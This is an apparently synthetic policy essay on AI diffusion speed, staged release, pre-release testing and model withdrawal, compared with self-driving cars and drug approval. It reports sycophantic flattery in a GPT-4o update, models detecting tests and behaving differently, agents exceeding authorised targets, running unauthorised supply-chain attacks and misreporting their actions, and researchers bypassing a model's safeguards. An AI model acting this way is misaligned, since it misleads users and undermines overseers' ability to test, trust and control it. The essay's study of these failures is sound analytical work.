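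Unequal access matters more when the product helps people defend themselves. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had Mythos. A small hospital outside the programme may benefit when its software supplier fixes a flaw, but it cannot use the model to check its own systems. A lottery would be fine for deciding who gets a film recommender first, but it makes sense to give a security tool first to suppliers whose repairs protect many others.

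The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may not comply. If a cap kept 99 million people from using a carefully tested chatbot, and 60 million of them turned to a competitor three times as likely to harm them, the cap would nearly double the number of people harmed. A national law could bind every company that sells in the country, but users might still download foreign models. Guerreiro and colleagues consider international cooperation essential when AI does harm across borders.

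Downloadable models are hard to release in stages because once a developer publishes the files, anyone can copy them, and nobody can limit the number of users or recall the model. A regulator who wants a staged rollout has to require it before publication, for example by making the developer first offer the model as an online service with a limited number of users.

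## How fast AI has spread compared with earlier technologies

Most arguments for treating AI differently assume that it spreads unusually fast. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 earlier technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. They adopted newer technologies sooner after invention than older ones.

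ChatGPT's first two months are not directly comparable with those 45 years, because the two periods start at different points. ChatGPT's starts at its public release, while Comin and Hobijn count from a technology's invention. Researchers built early artificial neural networks in the 1950s, so counting from then, AI chatbots took more than 60 years to reach the public.

A technology's arrival in a country is also a poor guide to how many people there will use it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they use them. Online services have cut the delay in arrival to almost nothing in many countries, but widespread use may take as long as ever.

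### Households and individuals

A fairer comparison starts when ordinary people could first get the product. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, collected growth rates for products in the United States, which imply roughly these waits:

| Product (year of launch) | Years to 10% of households | Years to 30% | Years to 50% |
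|---|---|---|---|
| Car (1898) | 17 | 23 | 28 |
| Washing machine (1904) | 26 | 52 | 61 |
| Personal computer (1975) | 11 | 21 | 25 |
| Mobile phone (1983) | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| Internet (1989) | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| DVD player (1997) | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch (*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*). By May 2026 the share had risen to 62% (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). Generative AI therefore passed 50% within three and a half years of ChatGPT's launch, half the time the DVD player took.

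AI has some advantage in this comparison because anyone can try a chatbot for free, while a household had to buy a DVD player. Generative AI's growth has also slowed, from about 22 percentage points a year in its first two years to about 11 a year since then. The later rate is close to the internet's when it went from 30% to 50% of households.

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer (PC) and the internet, measuring each from its first mass-market product. They found that generative AI had spread faster than both overall, and that at work it had spread faster than the PC. The result for work seems less secure. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, in its working-paper version, reported overall use of nearly 40% in late 2024 and adoption at work that was only as fast as the PC's.

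The choice of starting date also makes a big difference here. Harvard Gazette (2024), reporting on the first version, put adoption at 20% after three years for the PC and after two for the internet. Woo and Magee's figures imply that reaching 20% took about 16 years for the PC and eight for the internet, because they start earlier and count households instead of individuals. Generative AI spread faster by either measure, so the claim about individual use is fairly safe.

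### The race to 100 million users

The most popular evidence that AI has spread quickly is a chart of how long various products took to reach 100 million users. The comparison goes back to a February 2023 Reuters report, which Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* summarises. ChatGPT reached that number faster than TikTok, which took nine months, and Instagram, which took two and a half years.

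The figure of 100 million monthly ChatGPT users was an estimate by the bank UBS, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI's own figures for weekly users begin at 100 million in November 2023, almost a year after launch.

The choice of launch date also complicates these comparisons. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts Facebook's time to reach a billion users at eight and a half years, while BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts it at six. Both may be right, since Facebook opened to students in 2004 and to the general public in 2006.

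A more serious problem is that some of these products needed new equipment and others did not. Some versions of the chart go back to the telephone, which required a wire to every house. In 2022, people could open ChatGPT for free in the browser of a phone they already owned. Its two-month figure leaves out the decades that companies had already spent laying cables and selling phones.

The number of people online has also grown. To reach 100 million users, a service has to attract 10% of the people online if there are 1 billion of them, but only 2% if there are 5 billion. Later services will therefore tend to reach that number sooner even if people are no keener on them.

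The raw number of users is still the right measure of exposure to harm. Following a chatbot's dangerous advice does the same harm whether or not the user already owned a phone. Existing networks explain why ChatGPT spread so fast, but they would help almost any free app in the same way, as the early growth of Threads showed.

By OpenAI's own counts, ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 1.2 billion by late September 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, an OpenAI executive said that ChatGPT had gained the last 200 million in two months. In early December OpenAI was still reporting "over 1.2 billion", so either growth had slowed sharply or the company had not updated the figure.

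### Firms and hours of use

Estimates of AI use in American workplaces vary widely between surveys. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. In these surveys, about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

All three can be true because most firms are small but most people work for larger ones. For example, an economy might have 95 firms with 10 employees each and 5 firms with 1,000 each. If 13 of the small firms and all 5 large ones use AI, then 18% of firms use it, but about 86% of employees work at one of those firms. If half of those employees use AI themselves, then 43% of all workers use it.

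Estimates of AI use also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. That November it began asking about "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The old question had missed uses such as marketing and accounting. Several early papers had concluded from the low figures that AI was spreading slowly among firms, but the St. Louis Fed attributes those figures mostly to the wording.

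On the broader question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that, between those two surveys, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order. The change seems to have made little difference. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's average of the six surveys up to early October was 40.7%.

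FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the Census figure for that month. The data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers are probably keener on new software than most firms. EIG, an American think tank, says businesses have adopted AI remarkably fast compared with earlier physical technologies, but adds that AI is not yet ubiquitous.

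AI's spread looks much more modest when measured by hours of use. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed Americans in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the past week, but it assisted only 6.3% of all work hours. If these users work average hours, they use it for about 16% of their work time, the equivalent of less than one workday a week.

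Surveys of business owners and executives suggest that many firms use AI only to a limited extent. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Although 69% of firms used AI, the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten had seen no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over three years. Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses that had taken part in its training programme, a group that may be unusually ambitious. Of these, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

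### Work where mistakes are dangerous

The risk of serious accidents depends most on whether people use AI in tasks where a mistake could hurt someone. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which they performed and which they regularly used generative AI for. Nobody reported using it to help with medical procedures, take specimens from patients, drive trucks or inspect electrical systems for defects. By contrast, about 61% of workers who read documents to gather technical information used it for that task.

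These zeros may understate AI use. Bick and colleagues included tasks with as few as 20 answers, and by the rule of three, the true rate for such a task could still be as high as 15%. The survey also misses AI that workers do not notice, such as software inside a scanner.

Industry-wide adoption rates can easily mislead because they don't show what businesses use AI for. In the Census survey to 4 October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than businesses in general. Many of them may use it for letters and billing, which should worry a regulator much less than its use in surgery.

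But mistakes in some desk jobs can also be dangerous. About 85% of information security analysts and 82% of network administrators used generative AI at work, among the three highest rates of any occupation. Some of these people protect the computers of hospitals and power companies. It is unclear from the survey how many of them let AI change a firewall and how many only use it to write reports, but AI may be spreading into critical work much faster in IT departments than in operating theatres.

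### When a new model replaces an old one

Adoption figures miss the spread of a new model to a service's existing users, who get it without choosing to. Woo and Magee acknowledge a similar gap in their own field. When a much better version of a product replaces the original, researchers either do not count this as diffusion or treat the new version as a separate product.

New versions of physical goods spread slowly because people keep what they have. A car maker can fit better brakes this year, but last year's cars stay on the road with the old brakes. A company that runs a chatbot can change the model for all its users at once.

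In the earlier example, a fault harms 1 in 10,000 people at first use, and engineers recognise it after 50 cases. A service gaining 100 million users a year would produce those cases in about two days. If a company instead gives a new model to 1 billion weekly users, who arrive evenly over the week, the cases appear in about five minutes. But each further day before the company removes the model exposes about 143 million people and harms about 14,300 of them, compared with 27 people harmed a day in the growing service.

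Search engines and social networks were changing their rankings for huge numbers of people at once long before AI companies began replacing models this way. CrowdStrike's faulty update also reached millions of computers at once. A new model probably changes more of what a product does than most software updates do, but this varies a lot between models.

A new model replaces the old one this quickly only when the company makes it the default. When "thinking" models were optional in ChatGPT, hardly any free users chose them.

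New models also appear often. Epoch AI (2026) found that the lead on its capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026. The median leader kept its place for about seven weeks, so a six-month review of the best model would usually finish after others had overtaken it. However, a model can take the lead by a tiny margin, and most people do not switch chatbots whenever the ranking changes. The figure therefore measures how fast the best models improve, and is only weak evidence of how fast improvements reach users.

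### Does faster improvement mean faster spread?

Woo and Magee found that products tend to spread faster when their core technology improves faster. They studied 18 products, from cars and washing machines to MRI scanners, that American households, farms or hospitals adopted during the twentieth century or soon after. For each product, they calculated how many percentage points of its market it gained per year, first up to 10%, then from 10% to 30% and from 30% to 50%. They also estimated how fast its core technology improved. Electric motors, which drive washing machines, delivered about 3% more power per kilogram each year, while the number of transistors on a PC's microprocessor grew by about 36%.

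They then fitted this equation:

ln(speed) = m + αN + βC + γk

Here k is the rate of improvement in percent per year, N marks products for farms and hospitals, C marks expensive household products, and m is a constant. For the first 10% of the market, γ was 0.0213, so a technology that improved by 10 percentage points more per year spread about 24% faster (e^0.213 ≈ 1.24). The difference in improvement rates between electric motors and microprocessors would roughly double the speed. Between 30% and 50% of the market, the estimated effect was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

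This is weak evidence that improvement causes the faster spread. Five of the products are household appliances that share a single improvement rate, the one for electric motors, yet the refrigerator reached 10% of homes almost four times as fast as the dishwasher. Every product eventually reached more than half its market, so the study leaves out technologies that improved quickly and still failed. Newer products tended to have faster-improving technology, but they also had richer buyers, and the equation does not control for launch date.

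A technology can improve quickly but spread slowly. MRI scanners improved faster than anything else in the sample, at about 48% a year, but took roughly 24 years to reach half of American hospitals.

If the pattern holds for AI, markets will tend to adopt a risky technology more quickly when it improves faster, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman recommend adopting it more slowly. The effect was also strongest while the first 10% of the market was adopting, when people have had the least time to learn about harms.

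### Which claims of unprecedented speed hold

| What is spreading | Recent figure | Is the speed unprecedented? | Harms for which it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by individuals | 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 | Probably, compared with the PC, the internet and household products | Advice that hurts someone on first use |
| Use at work, in hours | 6.3% of US work hours | Unclear without early figures for other technologies | Harms that build up with use |
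| Use by firms | 25% of US firms | Fast compared with older physical technologies, according to EIG | Dependence that is hard to reverse |
| Use in hands-on dangerous tasks | No reported use in several tasks | No sign of it | Injuries and accidents |
| A new model in an existing service | Up to about 1 billion people within days | Faster than any adoption of a new product, but large online services already made such changes | Faults that the old model did not have |

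The case that AI has spread faster than any earlier technology is strongest for individual use and weakest for dangerous hands-on work. Regulators should assume that a fault in a chatbot's new default model could reach millions of teenagers before anyone finds it, but they probably still have time to set a standard for AI in operating theatres before most hospitals adopt it.

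## What tests can find before release, and what can be undone after it

How much a longer review helps depends on which faults tests can find and whether people can undo the harm from faults the tests miss.

### An update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began switching ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers put pleasing people ahead of honesty. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

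OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding generally gave good results. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on sensitive subjects such as suicide. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Some of the experts who chat with each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

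The A/B test was a poor way to detect flattery because people tend to enjoy being flattered. During training, OpenAI had rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test also counted thumbs-ups, so it partly relied on the same signal that had probably caused the problem. Testing a hundred times as many users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. Testers can use the rule of three to work out how many people they need, but not whether they are measuring the right outcome.

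By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users would get it later that day. OpenAI therefore took about two days from the end of the rollout to detect the problem, and about two more to respond.

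ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company did not say how many used the faulty version. If the weekly users arrived evenly over the week, nearly 290 million would have opened ChatGPT within four days. The number affected is probably lower, because some used other models and the first repair came on the Sunday.

A fairly simple test could have revealed this fault. For example, testers could have shown the model a bad business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and compared its replies. OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, try some versions on volunteers first, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics were good. These changes make sense, but the company concedes that its tests will never catch everything, and the next fault will probably be one that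 nobody thought to test for.

### Why a crash test predicts more than a chatbot test

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) think the problem is more fundamental than a few missing tests. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, they argue that a test supports a claim about safety only if a causal theory links its result to what will happen later.

Physical theory lets regulators apply crash test results to speeds they haven't tested. The force on a car is its mass times its acceleration, and a car that crashes at a lower speed decelerates less. If a car protects its passengers at 50 km/h, it should therefore also protect them at 40 or 30. Drug trials also draw on theory, though a less exact one. Doctors know that body weight affects how a drug works, so they can recruit patients of different weights and apply the results to similar people later.

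Stanovsky and colleagues argue that nothing comparable exists for deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model produces good outputs, but nobody can tell from those numbers which features of a request the model responds to. Their example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests from children. Suppose every dangerous request in the regulator's test contains the word "help" and no safe request does. A model could pass by refusing any request with that word. It might then give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked without saying "help". They conclude that no set of test questions, however large, can show how such a model will behave. They would require human approval of the model's decisions in high-risk uses and clear warnings in others.

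This conclusion seems too strong. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. Trials could show that it helped because, when trial patients resemble later patients, the average result applies to both, whatever the mechanism. The same reasoning applies to testing chatbots. A handful of requests might miss the toy's reliance on the word "help", but 100,000 requests from real conversations would probably include some dangerous requests that don't use the word. Williams and colleagues sampled this way when they had a new model respond to past ChatGPT conversations.

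But sampling works only while people keep using the product in much the same way. Children invent new games, and attackers look for requests that the testers left out. A theory like the one behind crash tests would let a regulator predict what happens under untested conditions. Without one, good test results are reasonable evidence about ordinary use next month, but much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse or new uses.

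### Models that recognise a test

Even a representative test is misleading if the model behaves differently when tested. Researchers have found that advanced models can often tell a test from ordinary use. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that, for this reason, "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

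Volkswagen designed a similar fault into its diesel cars. Their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test lasted. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their exhaust on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the trick. An AI model could come to behave this way without anyone programming it to, because training may reward whatever gets it through the test. The remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, or to monitor real use.

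Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to use a test to learn much about situations outside it. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to groups of models that act on their own, because more things can vary. But Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat at their tasks to serve some long-term goal.

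Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. According to a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. This case supports a longer review much better than the GPT-4o case does, because SecureBio knew what it wanted to test and had to narrow its assessment.

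Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the findings depend on the choice of test. In the test reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and counted how often they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models carried out a supply-chain attack without permission. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others will install.

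| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra, the newer model, looks much safer than the older one in the first test and much more dangerous in the second. OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face break-in, so the good result may mean only that Astra no longer repeats that failure. AISI counted completed attacks, so Astra may look worse because it succeeded where the older model tried and failed. AISI also switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards and warned that the models may have behaved differently because they knew they were in a simulation. The two results may be compatible, but a regulator who saw only one of them could easily have worried about the wrong model.

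### When tests stop a release

Tests can still catch serious faults. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September because of what its own tests found, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The model was less likely than its predecessor to give up before finishing a task, but it was worse at staying within users' limits and at accurately reporting what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

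OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra after tests in August left it unable to rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company then expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

A regulator usually learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. Suppose that 20% of new models have a serious fault, and that a test catches the fault in 60% of faulty models but also fails 5% of sound ones. The chance that a model is faulty rises from 20% to 75% if it fails, but falls only to about 10% if it passes. This test is well worth running, but a pass does not prove that a model is safe. The difference is larger for models that can recognise tests, because a model that breaks the rules even when it may have recognised a test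 will probably break them in ordinary use too.

OpenAI was also looking for this kind of fault, because its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. It had no test for the fault that mattered in GPT-4o. In effect, the testers had learned from earlier failures what to measure. This supports the argument for learning from experience, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, so learning the lesson did not require a public launch.

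The cancellation made users wait only a short time. On 17 November OpenAI released an improved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It is harder to tell whether the new model stays within its limits in ordinary work or has only become better at passing the tests.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are an AI technology that spread slowly, and developers tested them for years. In 2016 the research organisation RAND asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 is about 2.75,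 in hundreds of millions of miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence that self-driving cars are safe, because some of the comparisons it considered would take hundreds of billions of miles. Many people took this to mean that the cars could not be tested at all. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post, disputes that reading. It points out that showing a car is safer than a human driver takes far fewer miles if the car is ten times as safe than if it is 10% safer.

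A car with a tenth of the human death rate would have a 74% chance of driving RAND's 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the human rate would have only a 22% chance, so a test that allows no deaths over that distance would usually reject a car that could halve deaths.

Less severe crashes are more common, so developers can learn from them faster. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reports that human drivers in the places where it operates have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles. About 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that its cars did no worse. Applying this result to deaths alone requires assuming that a car which avoids serious injuries will also avoid deaths. Stanovsky and colleagues ask for this kind of causal link, and it is quite plausible for cars because the same sorts of collisions cause both. It is harder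 to say which minor failures of a chatbot would predict a disaster.

### What city-by-city rollout revealed

Waymo's service expanded from Phoenix into San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

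Evidence about the safety of Waymo's driverless cars grew as the fleet did. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies that compared the cars with human drivers. The first covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The second, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and could compare 11 types of crash separately. According to Waymo, it found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

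Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have had only one or two over the distance in the first study, so even a perfect record would have proved little about serious injuries. They would have had about 12 over the distance in the second study. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance RAND's test requires. The company's latest figures imply about 3 serious crashes over that distance, compared with 58 for human drivers. But at RAND's rate, human drivers would have caused only about 3 deaths, which is still too few for a strong comparison of deaths.

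These are Waymo's own calculations, but other evidence points the same way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, studied about 50 million miles and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Its report, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), put Waymo's crash rate 68% below human drivers'. Insurance claims avoid some of the problems of police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims.

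The results differ between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had little data, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's figures for crashes with injuries show the largest improvement of the four in San Francisco, at 90%. The two analyses count different crashes, and Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The overall improvement is therefore much more certain than the ranking of cities. Still, nobody could have predicted San Francisco's result from Phoenix's, which is a good reason to check each new city separately.

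The record is also limited because the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, as analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out. The findings of *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, apply only to the driverless vehicles it examined. Its researchers sorted crashes by reading descriptions of them, a method they say will become impractical as fleets grow.

Waymo's rollout is a strong example of staged release, but expanding slowly into new cities would have revealed much less without good crash records. US rules require the company to report crashes to the federal government, and decades of police records show how often human drivers crash on similar roads. A chatbot company that expanded just as slowly would learn little about emotional reliance if nobody measured it among early users or knew how common it was among everyone else.

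### Withdrawing a model from its users

A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually just switch it off, whereas Waymo would have to take cars off the road to withdraw its service. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and Willison (2026), a programmer who ran a script to see when the model would stop responding, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

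The government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stopped more harmless requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and users got the model back on 1 July, after about 18 days.

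This episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours and later restore it with a fix. In Gans's model, such reversibility makes it much safer to learn from use. But the order came only three days after launch, when few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5, and older Anthropic models were still available. If hospitals had run their appointment systems on it for two years, switching it off could have done more harm than leaving it on. This is a new form of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a model may remain easy to withdraw but people become less willing to withdraw it as they come to depend on it.

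A mistaken withdrawal also does harm. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same, its customers lost a useful product for 18 days with little gain in security.

### Published weights

A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the company's planned open model for more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him explaining that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back."

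Suppose a fault in a model lets criminals do $1 million of damage a day. If the developer hosts the model, notices the damage after three days and withdraws it a day later, the total is $4 million. If criminals have downloaded the weights and go on using them for two years, the total is $730 million. A test with an even chance of finding the fault before release would save $2 million on average in the first case and $365 million in the second. The daily damage would probably fall as people improved their defences, but the test would still be worth far more before a release of the weights than before a hosted release.

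If an open-weight model turns out to be faulty, its developer can remove the files from its website and publish a corrected version. Many ordinary users would switch, but a criminal who wants the fault will keep the old version. A review of open weights should therefore examine what the model can do with its safeguards removed. The case for a strict test is strongest when no similar model is available to download.

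Weights that nobody can recall also have advantages. The order that cut off Fable 5 could not have taken a downloaded model away from a foreign hospital that relied on it.

### Effects that outlast the model

Even withdrawing a model completely does not reverse the effects it has already had. Dutch tax officials used a self-learning risk model to choose childcare benefit claims for checking, as part of a system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Dropping the model could not undo the debts and broken families, and compensation took years.

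Habits may survive a product's withdrawal because people find a way to continue them. When ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in spring 2023, after an order from the data protection authority, people there made more use of tools that disguise a user's location, which suggests that some were unwilling to give it up after only a few months. It does not show how long the habit would have lasted if they had found no way around the block. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o's five days of flattery contain no measurements of whether users acted on its advice or came to expect more agreement from people.

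The evidence is somewhat better for skills. Doctors at four clinics in Poland found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before they began using AI to spot them, and in about 22% of those done without AI afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. In an experiment at a Turkish high school, pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did worse in an exam without it than pupils who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. Both studies show that people can perform worse once the AI is gone, but neither shows that the loss is permanent, and the doctors may well have recovered with practice.

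Withdrawing a technology can harm people who have come to rely on it emotionally. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend. After many complaints, the company gave paying subscribers the old model back within days. The complaints show that some people were strongly attached to the model, but not how common such attachment was or how long the distress would have lasted. To find out, researchers would have to follow a representative group of users, including those who never complained.

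The evidence on changed institutions comes mostly from older technologies, such as the cars that reshaped cities. Schools can go back to handwritten exams fairly quickly, but a firm that stops training junior staff because AI does their work may notice the problem only when it runs short of experienced people ten years later. Training juniors again would then take years to fill the gap. This danger is plausible, but chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, which is too short a time to show how large it is.

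Harms differ both in how well tests can find them and in how far people can undo them.

| Type of harm | Can testers find it before release? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious technical faults, such as wrong train times | Usually | Mostly, with an update |
| Flattery and bad personal advice | Yes, if they test for it | The company can restore an older model in days, but users may already have acted on the advice |
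| AI agents exceeding their authority | Sometimes, but results depend heavily on the test | The company can stop the agents, but not always repair the damage |
| Deaths caused by self-driving cars | Not by test-driving alone, though less severe crashes give indirect evidence | No |
| Criminal misuse of a hosted model | Partly, since attackers may find ways that testers missed | The company can end access within hours, but cannot undo completed crimes |
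| Criminal misuse of published weights | Partly, if they also test the model without its safeguards | No, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Lost skills | Partly, by testing how people perform after the AI is gone | Perhaps, with practice |
| Emotional reliance | Poorly in short tests | Uncertain, and sudden withdrawal may hurt |
| Changed schools, firms and labour markets | Hardly at all in small trials | Slowly, and often at great cost |

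## What late and early approval have cost in medicine

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that turns out to be harmful or useless, or by rejecting or delaying a good one. Journalists can find the victims of a bad approval, but people who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it could have saved them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay against strict drug approval, places them in an "invisible graveyard". It argues that the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is too cautious because people blame it only for approving bad drugs.

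Approving a drug too late or too early does more harm when more people use it. Suppose a new drug saves one life a month for every 100,000 patients who take it, but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 50 of every 100,000 patients before anyone withdrew the drug. Further tests would certainly find the fault.

| Patients | Lives lost per month of delay | Expected deaths that the tests would prevent |
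|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 million | 100 | 500 |

In both cases, the tests are worth the wait if they take less than five months. The number of patients doesn't change this limit because it multiplies both columns.

A drug that spreads faster can justify longer testing before approval. Suppose two drugs each reach 10 million patients and keep them for decades, but one reaches that number immediately while the other gains 1 million patients a year. If a fault goes unnoticed for a year, the expected deaths are 500 for the fast drug and 50 for the slow one. But a month's delay eventually leads to 100 deaths for either drug, because all 10 million patients lose a month of treatment. The fast drug therefore justifies five months of tests, and the slow one only about two weeks. This result holds only if people keep using the drug long after it has finished spreading.

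### The American law of 1962

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the FDA objected within 180 days that the company had not shown the drug was safe. This was enough to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in thousands of European babies, off the American market. Congress responded to the disaster by also requiring proof that a drug worked and removing the time limit on the FDA's decision.

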